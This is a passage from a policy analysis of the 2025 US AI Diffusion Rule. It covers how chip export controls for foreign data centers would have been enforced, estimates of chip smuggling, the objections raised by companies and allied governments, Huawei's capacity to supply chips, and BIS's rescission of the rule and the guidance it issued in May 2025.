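An operator under the 2025 rule would have filed four times a year, with inventory reports due on January 15 and July 15 and chip counts by facility due on February 1 and August 1. The counts would have covered the whole corporate group and accounted for chips lost, damaged, moved or resold. BIS would also have used the February and August dates to check whether American companies were keeping at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company could have fallen below half in March without breaking that limit, provided it was back to at least half by August 1.

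BIS seems to have made a drafting mistake in the most important count, that of installed chips. The detailed reporting instructions exclude "countries not listed" as allies, which would leave out the middle countries the program was for. BIS almost certainly meant the opposite, because it asks for a complete count by facility at the start of the same paragraph.

BIS could have checked operators' reports against their suppliers' records. Companies reexporting chips to a VEU from another foreign country had to report the quantity and value twice a year, and exporters in the United States had to declare their shipments. If suppliers had reported sending 20,000 H100s to a Malaysian site and the operator had listed 18,000, BIS would have known to investigate that site.

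Inspectors could review an operator's records and visit its facilities. Operators had to keep their records for five years and provide them on request. The records included the logs of customer use that BIS required as a security measure, so an inspector could have asked how a customer was using the chips even though the regular reports no longer covered this. An operator in Malaysia could still have refused an inspection, since US officials have no power to search a building there. BIS's remedy would have been to revoke the operator's status.

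### Losing VEU status

BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an authorization in whole or in part. Revocation could follow if the operator broke a condition or failed to cooperate with BIS, or if an arrangement with the host government ended. Everything in the application counted as a continuing statement of fact, so an operator had to report significant changes promptly. If a Chinese investor bought a large stake and the operator didn't report it, both the stake and the failure to report would have been violations.

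The conditions included no set period for operators to fix a fault before BIS acted, and no provision for chips already in the data center. Revocation would have stopped new deliveries under the authorization, but thousands of working H100s would have remained abroad with an operator that BIS no longer trusted.

A company could also lose its status because US policy had changed. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) withdrew the VEU status of foreign-owned chip factories in China. BIS called the program a "loophole" that gave a few foreign manufacturers a privilege no US-owned factory had, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. BIS planned to license what those factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand. A data center operator treated the same way could have kept its existing site running but could not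 have expanded.

### BIS's staff and budget

BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in 2025, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers check many kinds of exports besides AI chips. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and raised this to $235 million for 2026. That money pays for writing rules, reviewing licenses and investigating violations across every controlled technology.

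At an assumed $30,000 per H100, BIS's 2025 budget would have bought about 6,400 chips, or 2% of the number one National VEU could have held in one country by 2027. BIS could probably have supervised a few large approved sites with this staff, especially if it had brought in officials from the other three departments. It would have needed more people in the region to check dozens of sites each year in Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam.

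### How many chips reach China

All estimates of chip smuggling are rough because customs records don't count smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, draws on press investigations and other public evidence of smuggling. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That median is nearly three times the number of H100s that BIS planned to license for an ordinary middle-tier country over three years.

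The range is too wide to rely much on the median alone, but separate reporting by the *Financial Times* gives some support to the middle of the range. The newspaper reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 to $60,000 each, this would be about 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 67,000 to 133,000 a year if the pace had continued.

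Court cases make the lowest figures look unlikely. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. They had used false shipping documents to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips over about eight months. This one detected case involved roughly 5,000 chips, half of the study's lower bound for a whole year.

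In a smaller case, the AI Diffusion Rule's reporting thresholds might have helped little. In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They alleged that 400 A100s, an older model, had reached China before agents stopped later shipments. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so 400 total about 2 million. The low-volume exception's threshold for advance notice to BIS was 3.2 million per shipment.

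Neither case involved an approved data center. In both, the alleged deception was about who was buying the chips or where they were going, so inspecting VEU sites would not have caught it. The VEU program could have helped indirectly, by steering large orders toward buyers that BIS had already vetted and making other large orders stand out. But BIS would still have had to investigate small buyers it had not vetted.

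The government has also published little of its own evidence. BIS named Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as diversion risks in November 2026 without giving country-by-country reasons, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out.

### Paper audits

Checking paperwork is the cheapest way to supervise many sites. BIS could have compared suppliers' and operators' figures for every VEU from Washington, and a false figure would have been hard to hide unless both sides reported it. The comparison works best at delivery because it can miss chips that are moved later. If an operator correctly reported receiving 20,000 chips, then moved 500 of them and kept reporting 20,000, the figures would still match.

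The annual outside assessment covered only the NIST controls, not the chip limits or customer restrictions. Under the usual arrangement, the operator would also have chosen and paid the assessor. FedRAMP accreditation gave assessors a reputation to protect, but an assessor known for issuing failing assessments might still have struggled to find new clients.

### Site visits

An inspector doesn't have to count every chip. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 H100s at a site are missing. If the inspector picks serial numbers at random from the operator's list and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing after *n* checks is about

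1 − (0.99)^n

About 300 checks give a 95% chance of detecting the theft. A small team could do this in a short visit if it chooses the serial numbers itself and can read them from the hardware. Small thefts are much harder to detect. If only 20 chips are missing, a 95% chance requires about 2,800 checks.

Visits can also reveal things that no report would mention, such as an unguarded door or racks that nobody has switched on. Their main weakness is that they are rare. An operator that expects one visit every two years has a long time to move chips between inspections, and with one officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia, even that schedule might have been hard to meet.

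### Chips that report their location

The ping times that BIS suggested to National VEU applicants could have covered the months between visits. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds puts the chip within

distance ≤ 100 × t kilometers

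A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 kilometers from the nearest part of China, so a reply that fast to a server there could rule out a move to China. It could not prove that the chip was still in Malaysia, because Singapore is only about 300 kilometers away.

The method would have been harder to use in the Emirates because parts of the coast of Iran, which is under an arms embargo, are about 160 kilometers from Dubai. A server in Dubai would have needed a reply within about 1.6 milliseconds to rule out Iran, and ordinary network delays could easily exceed that. The remedy is to put servers very close to the data center.

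Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so they cause false alarms but not false assurance. The more serious risk is that another device replies in the chip's place. To prevent this, the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can extract, and BIS would have needed to trust whoever managed the keys.

BIS asked applicants only to describe their ability to do this and did not require any particular technology. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed making location verification compulsory for advanced chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could show data center customers where their chips were. Optional software can help an honest operator prove its compliance, but a smuggler would leave it off. Foreign buyers may also fear that chips that can report their location could be disabled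 remotely.

Because BIS had few officers, its best plan would have been to require location checks at large VEU sites and send inspectors where a chip failed to respond. It would still have needed random visits to confirm that the location checks worked.

Location checks could not have shown who was renting the chips. BIS would have needed the usage reports it dropped in 2025 to find that out, and someone able to judge whether the reports were true.

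## Objections from companies and allied governments, and the replies

Most of the companies and governments that criticized the AI Diffusion Rule in early 2025 objected mainly to its country groups and chip limits, and said little about audits, guards or inspections. American companies also complained that BIS had consulted nobody, that the rule would burden ordinary computing, and that it would hand foreign markets to China.

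### Consultation

Oracle, an American software and cloud company, attacked the rule before BIS published it. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (December 2024), its executive vice president Ken Glueck called the draft a worse idea than the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan to give the US government access to encrypted calls. In a second post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), he complained that the government had held no consultation and was rushing out more than 200 pages just before a change of president.

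Nvidia said the AI Diffusion Rule had been "drafted in secret" and without proper legislative review. Two trade associations, one for chip companies and one for makers of chipmaking equipment, complained in a letter to President Biden, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025).

BIS's legal answer was that the Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from the usual duty to take public comments first. BIS also accepted comments on this rule until the middle of May, when companies would have had to start complying. In 2023, it had asked cloud companies for their views on remote access. A long public consultation would also have risked giving Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the AI developer sent to BIS in April, warned that any delay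 would do so.

The companies still had a good case, because BIS had already chosen the country groups and percentages when it asked for comments, and the officials who chose them were about to leave office. The risk of stockpiling was also a poor reason not to consult allied governments in private. Poland's digital ministry told the Polish Press Agency that nobody had ever consulted it (*Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*, 2025).

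### Ordinary computing

Nvidia argued that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs. This was mostly wrong, because the exception for consumer hardware would have let exporters send gaming computers to Poland or India without a license.

Glueck's argument about cloud services was stronger. Banks use AI chips to detect fraud and companies use them in business software, so hundreds or thousands of ordinary data centers already contain them. Glueck thought BIS should regulate only the very large clusters that can train the most advanced models. He wrote that these clusters are easy to spot because they use so much electricity.

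The difficulty with this proposal is that a smuggler could buy small lots of chips in several countries and send them all to one data center in China. American officials might well see that data center in satellite images, but they could not inspect it or switch it off.

Defenders could also point to the low-volume exception. The National's *US Commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025) repeats the government's assurance that orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips would need no license. This was a good answer for a hospital or a bank, but it was less useful to a cloud company because BIS counted purchases by the whole corporate group. A company adding 100 H100s a year in each of 20 middle countries would have exceeded the limit with 2,000 chips, even though each site would have been too small to interest anyone training a frontier model. It would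 then probably have applied for Universal VEU status and had to meet the full security conditions at small sites.

Glueck was working from a draft, and some of his details don't match the rule that BIS published. He expected companies to have 60 days to comply, but they got 120. He also asked whether replacement chips would count toward the limits. Under the published rule, chips that a VEU took out of use stopped counting.

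### The European Union's single market

The European Commission responded on January 13, the day the US government released the rule. In a joint statement, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's interest. They described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk".

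Ten of the EU's 27 members were listed allies. The other 17, named in the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), were middle countries. The Polish research institute PISM pointed out in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) that these included all 13 countries that had joined the EU since 2004. The other four were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal.

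Within the EU's single market, a company can generally move goods or open a branch in another member country much as it would at home. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, however, a German cloud company moving 5,000 of its own H100s from Frankfurt to Prague would have needed US authorization, because the move counted as a reexport of controlled chips to a middle-tier country. A Czech competitor would have faced limits even at a site in Frankfurt, because it was based in the Czech Republic.

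The rule would have given companies a reason to put their data centers and headquarters in ten EU member states rather than the other 17, which is the kind of incentive the single market exists to remove. Members of the European Parliament also said the split endangered the EU's common approach to AI.

The rule also made it harder for the EU to negotiate as one body, since each country left off the list of allies could seek a better deal for itself. *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reported that the Commission was trying to coordinate a single response and had asked member states to tell it about their own talks with Washington. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, asked the US to treat the EU as a single entity and give all member states the status of listed allies.

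The argument for treating EU members differently is reasonable, though open borders weaken it. The EU has common rules on exporting sensitive technology, but national authorities issue the licenses and catch smugglers, and some do this better than others. A single designation for the whole EU would also have given unrestricted access to chips to Hungary, whose government had courted Chinese investment, including from Huawei. But because there are no customs checks between Germany and Poland, a smuggler in Warsaw could have had a German accomplice order the chips.

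BIS published general criteria, such as a country's measures against diversion, but did not explain its decisions country by country. Nobody outside the government could tell how Portugal or Luxembourg had failed to meet the criteria. Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy* reports that when members of the European Parliament asked about this in February, a Commission trade official answered that the United States "has simply not given us an explanation".

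### Poland

Poland's ministers reacted angrily. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said it showed that Washington did not understand that Poland was a loyal ally. Days before the decision, he had promised parliament that Poland would become a European leader in building AI factories.

Yet the limit was far above what Poland was using. PISM estimated that the country had around 5,000 advanced chips, mostly in universities and research centers, compared with an allocation of about 50,000. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) reports that Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski, also put current use below 10% of the limit and expected no harm to Polish AI in 2025 or 2026, though he was worried about the longer term.

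After the US announced that it would drop the rule, Polish foreign minister Radosław Sikorski called the dispute "a storm in a teacup" in PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*. He said the quota was five times what Poland needed, but the government had been annoyed at being put in a category.

This objection rested on more than wounded pride. The Warsaw computer scientist Piotr Sankowski read the document as a message that middle countries should forget about developing their own superintelligence. He was close to right, since the rule was designed to keep them about a year behind the largest clusters. A country that hopes to attract data centers also has to worry about how investors see it. The label did not deter every investor, however, as Microsoft announced a $700 million expansion in Poland in February 2025, while the rule was still in place.

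### Switzerland, Israel, India and the Gulf

Guy Parmelin, the Swiss economics minister, said the categories were hard to understand. He asked whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow development in Switzerland (Swissinfo, *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*). The Swiss government later hired a Washington law firm, Akin Gump, to lobby for full access to the chips (Swissinfo, *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*).

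The Swiss science organization CH++ calculated that the country's allocation would buy only about 16,500 of the newest chips, and that Switzerland's 20 largest companies could easily use 60% of it. This sounds severe, but the companies might not have needed the allocation at all. Sixty percent of 790 million TPP, divided among 20 companies, is

0.6 × 790,000,000 ÷ 20 = 23,700,000 TPP each

The low-volume exception allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year outside the national allocation. An average company on CH++'s list could have bought its whole share under the exception in one year, but a company with unusually large plans could not have.

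The national supercomputing center said it had enough chips for now but might have trouble with an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. Its Alps machine has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. If each scores about the same as an H100, replacing all of them would have taken only 22% of the allocation. The main problem was that BIS had not set any limits for 2028 to 2032, so nobody could plan for those years.

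Israel had more influence in Washington than most middle-tier countries but got no quick exemption. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, for a waiver in February 2025. Lutnick made no promises, and a senior Trump administration official said "We can't start making exceptions right now", according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025). Axios described the immediate harm as mostly reputational. Calcalist reported that a parliamentary subcommittee had held an emergency meeting about the rule. Israel National News later quoted the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, praising the policy change.

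India had a stronger complaint about quantities. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) summarized an April meeting of Indian and American officials, companies and experts, held by Carnegie India. An executive from an American chip company said there that India would soon exceed its allocation of only about 17,000 next-generation chips. The 7% limit on American cloud companies might also have disrupted investments already planned in India.

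Participants recommended that the limits reflect a country's population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States. They agreed that the rule needed revising, though Chaudhuri and Mohanty also wrote that its security rationale "remains sound". The Indian government was meanwhile negotiating for easier terms, according to Grover's interview with a senior official at its technology ministry, *In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs*.

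The Takshashila Institution, an Indian research institute, replied to India's objection in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025). The paper explained that a single Indian company could have had 320,000 H100s by 2027 if it had qualified for National VEU status. That is about three times as many as in Colossus, the xAI supercomputer that was then the largest publicly known AI cluster.

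The Gulf states were "furious", according to the American think tank CFR. They had deep military and economic ties to the United States and expected better treatment. Some people in the region were more hopeful. AGBI's *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* (2025) noted that Microsoft's agreement with the Emirati company G42, and Google's with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, already had similar terms. The rule also offered the Gulf states their first published route to large numbers of chips.

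The Emirates eventually did better through direct negotiation. In November 2025, their ambassador welcomed a US authorization of chip exports in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025). A 2026 rule went further and let certain Emirati parties receive advanced chips without a license, as the law firm Covington explains in *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

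### How many critics opposed the security conditions

The table compares what nine critics said about each part of the rule. It leaves out the Gulf states and the American trade associations, whose views are known mainly from press and think-tank accounts.

| Critic | Country groups | Limits on chips | Security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Attacked the rule as a whole | Attacked the rule as a whole | Not mentioned |
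| Oracle (Glueck) | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| Microsoft | Opposed | Opposed | Supported |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Opposed | Opposed | Not mentioned |
| European Commission | Opposed | Opposed | Not mentioned |
| Polish ministers | Opposed | Worried about the long term | Not mentioned |
| Swiss economics minister | Questioned | Questioned | Not mentioned |
| Israeli prime minister | Asked for an exemption | Asked for an exemption | Not mentioned |
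| Carnegie India meeting | Wanted changes | Wanted changes | Wanted simpler rules |

Only Oracle clearly opposed the security conditions. The participants in India wanted BIS to simplify its requirements, arguing that most of the companies concerned already had safeguards against smuggling. CH++ warned that many organizations might find National VEU status hard to obtain, but it was describing an obstacle more than asking for weaker security.

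Glueck pointed out that the US government designed FedRAMP High for its own sensitive data, and that thousands of commercial data centers, including most of those in the United States, had no reason to meet it. Oracle had been through the process, which Glueck described as "not for the faint of heart". The objection has some force for a site that runs payroll software, but much less for one that holds tens of thousands of H100s or the weights of a leading model, which a foreign intelligence service would want.

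Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race* took nearly the opposite view. The company wanted the government to drop the numerical limits and stop putting friendly countries in a second group, but to keep the requirement for secure, certified data centers and the restrictions on who could use them. It also asked for more money for the Commerce Department to run the system.

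Microsoft had a commercial reason to like this combination, because it could spread the cost of compliance over a very large business and a new competitor in Malaysia could not. The proposal could still have been good policy, since it would have kept the part of the rule that protects chips and weights most directly and removed the part that offended allies.

A ceiling on how many chips an operator could hold would have limited the damage if BIS approved one that later turned out to be untrustworthy. Ceilings also gave the US something to trade for assurances from host governments. These are good reasons for some ceiling on newly approved or high-risk operators, but weaker ones for capping a well-run Microsoft data center in Warsaw.

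Governments and operators that did not object to the conditions for VEUs did not necessarily approve of them. A government that expected to get off the list of middle countries had no reason to study the conditions, and operators had not yet tried to comply with them. If BIS had enforced the rule, more operators might have agreed with Oracle.

### The defenders' case

The Biden administration wanted the rule to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, raise security standards abroad, and keep the largest AI projects in the US and its closest allies, while still letting most buyers get chips. It never claimed that Poland or Switzerland threatened the United States. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the rule perhaps the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history, and compared it to an equation meant to balance several aims.

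Researchers at RAND supplied part of the reasoning for the security requirements. Lennart Heim, who studied AI chips there, argued in January 2025 that the US could use its lead in chips to get foreign data centers to adopt its security standards. This leverage depended on buyers having no good alternative, so it would be temporary.

Anthropic defended the rule publicly more fully than any other company did. It argued that Chinese developers were short of computing power and knew it. It quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that Chinese labs might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same results. It also cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American labs had increased the computing power used in training about fivefold a year, and Chinese labs about threefold. If both rates held, the ratio of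 American to Chinese training computing power would grow by a factor of (5 ÷ 3)², or about 2.8, in two years.

Anthropic's comment then argued that controls on China alone would fail, since Chinese companies could set up shell companies in third countries faster than the US could blacklist them. A worldwide license requirement addresses this problem because a new company in Malaysia needs authorization too. Some of Anthropic's smuggling examples were poor evidence for this argument. It mentioned 53,000 chips that went to China through South Korea, but they were worth a total of $12 million, about $226 each, so they can't have been advanced AI chips. Better-documented cases involving H100s and A100s came to light later that year.

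Anthropic's other main argument was economic. Chips and electrical equipment were scarce, so a data center built abroad might mean one fewer in the United States. Anthropic feared that AI data centers would follow the same path as solar panels and batteries, which American companies pioneered but Chinese companies came to dominate. This argument partly answers Parmelin's question. Some of the rule's supporters wanted new data centers built in the United States instead of elsewhere, though they were not trying to slow Switzerland in particular.

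The scarcity of chips also weakens the claim that the rule would greatly reduce Nvidia's sales. If Nvidia could sell every chip it could get from TSMC, a limit on sales to India would have shifted chips to other customers without reducing total sales. The companies' concern makes more sense over a longer period, if supply catches up with demand and customers who went elsewhere don't come back.

Anthropic wanted BIS to change the rule as well as keep it:

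- Middle countries with good security and export controls should be able to move up and obtain more chips, possibly after signing an agreement with the United States.
- Countries with a high risk of smuggling should have to sign such an agreement before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies.
- BIS should lower the 1,700-chip limit of the low-volume exception, because an order of that size, worth about $40 million, was large enough to attract smugglers.
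- BIS should get more money and staff for enforcement.

The first proposal would have addressed much of the allies' complaint. With a published way to move up, Poland would have known what it had to do, whereas the 2025 rule offered it at most a doubled allocation. The third would have made Glueck's problem worse, since an even larger number of ordinary cloud sites would have needed BIS's approval. Anthropic left the choice of a new figure to the four departments that vet VEUs.

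Anthropic and Nvidia both had a commercial interest in the rule, though that doesn't determine whether their arguments are right. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs large numbers of chips, so it stood to gain from restrictions on foreign buyers, while Nvidia stood to lose because it sells chips.

Parts of the rule still had support after the decision to drop it. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked the Trump administration to include two of the rule's ideas in the replacement: incentives to keep most of the computing power for training frontier models in the US, and strong security requirements for data centers abroad. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) warned that replacing the framework with separate deals would leave the government with dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions that it did not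 have the staff to handle.

### Whether Huawei could have filled the gap

The companies' most serious warning was that limits on American chips would push other countries toward Chinese ones. Glueck wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80% and hand it to the Chinese. Microsoft predicted a repeat of what happened in 5G mobile networks, where Chinese suppliers rose quickly around the world. In AI chips, the main Chinese beneficiary would have been Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's.

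Glueck did not show how he reached 80%. The middle countries make up most of the world's countries, but the number of countries does not measure demand. A common reply to the critics, which CSIS discussed and The National (2025) quoted, was that most of the world's AI data center capacity was in the United States and the listed allies. But the markets CSIS was looking at, such as Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia, were growing fast, so their share of current capacity understates what American companies could have lost later.

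Huawei could benefit only if the limits left buyers short of American chips and it had enough chips of its own to sell to those buyers. Poland and Switzerland were well below their limits, and India was the most likely of the countries discussed here to run short.

Huawei was much further from being able to supply them. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. His estimate is more credible because he opposed the rule, which he had called ill-conceived a month earlier. He also warned that China was catching up quickly. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026.

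Anthropic's comment puts the 910C at 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of about 12,480 (780 × 16), roughly 79% of an H100's. The table shows what each year's output would amount to if every chip were a 910C and Huawei exported all of them.

| Huawei's output | Chips | In H100s | Country allocations it would equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Kessler's upper limit | 200,000 | 158,000 | 3.2 |
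| 2026, reported plan | 600,000 | 473,000 | 9.5 |

Even if Huawei had exported everything it made in 2025, its output would have matched the three-year allocations of about three of the more than 100 countries in the middle group. The 2026 figure is a plan, not a count of chips delivered, but it shows why the rule's defenders could not assume the gap would stay so wide.

The quality of the chips was another obstacle. By Anthropic's figures, Huawei's 910C does half as much computing per watt as the main chip in Nvidia's GB200, so its users pay for twice as much electricity to do the same work. Anthropic also cited an estimate that only 20% of the earlier 910B chips were made without defects. That estimate may have been out of date, since the *Financial Times* had reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised its yield to nearly 40%.

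Huawei's known efforts to export were small. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that it had offered a few thousand older chips to potential customers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had completed no deals. In May a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. By then BIS had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere might violate US export rules. The warning probably put some buyers off, which makes low foreign sales weaker evidence of low demand.

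Chinese developers' purchases are more revealing, because they had the strongest political reasons to choose Huawei. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips in early 2025, about 1.3 million of them, before the US restricted their sale. The H20 was a weakened model for the Chinese market, and Huawei's 910C is rated at several times its computing speed. Buyers still wanted the H20, probably for its fast memory and Nvidia's software, and some were also stockpiling.

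The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but after persistent technical problems it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. That December, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200s for 2026, nearly three times what Nvidia had in stock. In January 2026 BIS opened a route for such sales, under strict conditions that the law firm Morgan Lewis sets out in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese regulators, however, had discouraged some purchases of Nvidia chips to help domestic suppliers.

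The warning about Huawei looks wrong for 2025 and probably for 2026, because Huawei could not meet demand in its home market, let alone take over Nvidia's customers in a hundred others. But the rule never took effect, so nobody saw how buyers would have behaved once they reached a limit. Some might have started working with Huawei early, to prepare for when it had chips to spare.

China can also export AI models, not only chips. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who had coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and later joined Anthropic, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "doubling down" on spreading its AI abroad, even though Chinese labs were short of computing power. A Malaysian company can download a Chinese open model and run it on American chips. Limits on those chips would have done little to stop that and might have made small,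 efficient Chinese models more attractive to customers who couldn't get enough hardware for larger ones.

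## The withdrawal of May 2025 and the eighteen months that followed

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS said it would later formalize the rescission in a new regulation and issue a replacement rule "in the future", but gave no date for either.

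BIS argued that the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation and saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements", and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and promised to work with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping the technology from adversaries.

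These reasons closely match the complaints of American companies and allied governments. BIS did not specifically criticize the guards, audits or FedRAMP High standard, and it didn't say whether the replacement would include any of them.

The effect of the withdrawal on an operator depended on whether it had needed a license before January 2025. The Polish company with plans near Warsaw could now import its 20,000 H100s without a license or an assessor, and the American cloud company could install any number of chips in Malaysia. The Emirati company still needed a license under the 2023 controls, and it no longer had a published schedule of how many chips it could expect.

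### Three warnings issued the same day

BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies against using advanced Chinese AI chips and named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use or service an item covered by US export rules while knowing it is connected with a violation.

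BIS based the warning on how the chips were made. A Chinese chip this powerful had probably required American design software or chipmaking equipment. If so, the designer probably needed a US license to send its design to the factory, and the factory needed another to send back the finished chips. BIS thought at least one of these licenses was probably missing.

An operator that wanted to use Ascend chips was supposed to confirm with its supplier that BIS had authorized both steps. Few suppliers could have shown this, so the guidance was close to a ban for most operators. BIS made an exception for companies that obtained a chip only to test what it could do.

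The original press release warned against using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world". BIS later removed those words but kept the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates the revised release to May 16. China regarded the guidance as an attempt to ban its chips worldwide and threatened legal action against companies that followed it. A Malaysian operator with business in China therefore risked American penalties for using Ascend chips and Chinese penalties for refusing them because of the guidance.

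The VEU conditions would also have kept approved operators from depending on Chinese AI chips. The May guidance applied to every operator but didn't cover networking equipment, so a data center could keep its Huawei routers.

The second document was a policy statement from BIS (2025) on using American chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. BIS warned that a license might be necessary in three situations:

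- a supplier sends chips to a data center that will use them for such training;
- a data center that already has the chips turns them over to such training;
- an American person or company provides services that help with it.

In each case, the license requirement depended on "knowledge" that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or help develop weapons of mass destruction. Under export rules, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, and BIS warned companies not to "self-blind". An operator in Malaysia could still train a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer, but it needed to ask enough questions to be reasonably sure of the model's purpose.

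The VEU conditions BIS set in January restricted training by the number of operations. The May statement had no size threshold and relied instead on the model's purpose, which is much easier for a customer to hide. BIS tried to make up for this by threatening to put foreign companies on the Entity List for supporting such training, even if they had broken no rule. Losing access to American technology would be a severe penalty for a data center that depends on Nvidia.

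BIS's press release said this guidance covered both training and inference, but the policy statement covers only training. A company that rented chips to a Chinese customer to run a finished model therefore had little guidance.

The third document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), was mainly for companies selling chips. It lists 11 warning signs, such as a buyer with no record of advanced chip purchases before October 2022, a large order to a home address, or a data center that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling. BIS asked sellers to get written confirmation from the data center that the buyer was allowed to operate there and that the site could run the servers. It recommended that sellers visit the site or hire an independent auditor to check.

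BIS also advised closer scrutiny of data centers with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for such servers. If each H100 takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can run about 7,100 of them. At the efficiency assumed earlier, they would need about 13 months to complete 10^26 operations. As chips become more efficient, a site just under 10 megawatts can hold more computing power without attracting extra scrutiny, which would not happen with a threshold set in TPP.

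The warning signs went further than the policy statement on Chinese customers. BIS told sellers to be suspicious of any cloud company that could not confirm it had no users headquartered in China, though it had not prohibited cloud companies from having such users. An operator with one harmless Chinese customer might therefore have had trouble buying chips from a cautious supplier.

BIS did not ask operators to secure their sites in any of the three documents. The visits and audits in the diversion guidance were meant to confirm that a data center was real and had enough electricity for the servers. A building with no guards and an unlocked server room could have passed these checks. BIS also did not mention FedRAMP, staff vetting or the protection of model weights.

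The documents were not regulations either, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded*. They still mattered legally, because a company that ignored a published warning sign would have found it harder to argue later that it hadn't known about a violation. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* treated them as additional duties for that reason.

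### A rule that stayed in the regulations

An agency normally has to issue a new rule to remove an old one. BIS left the text of the AI Diffusion Rule in place until November 2026, so until then the published regulations still listed a license requirement for sending an H100 to Warsaw. After the May 2025 announcement, the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the regulations had not changed, but concluded that, for compliance purposes, the older rules appeared to apply again and the control on model weights was effectively gone.

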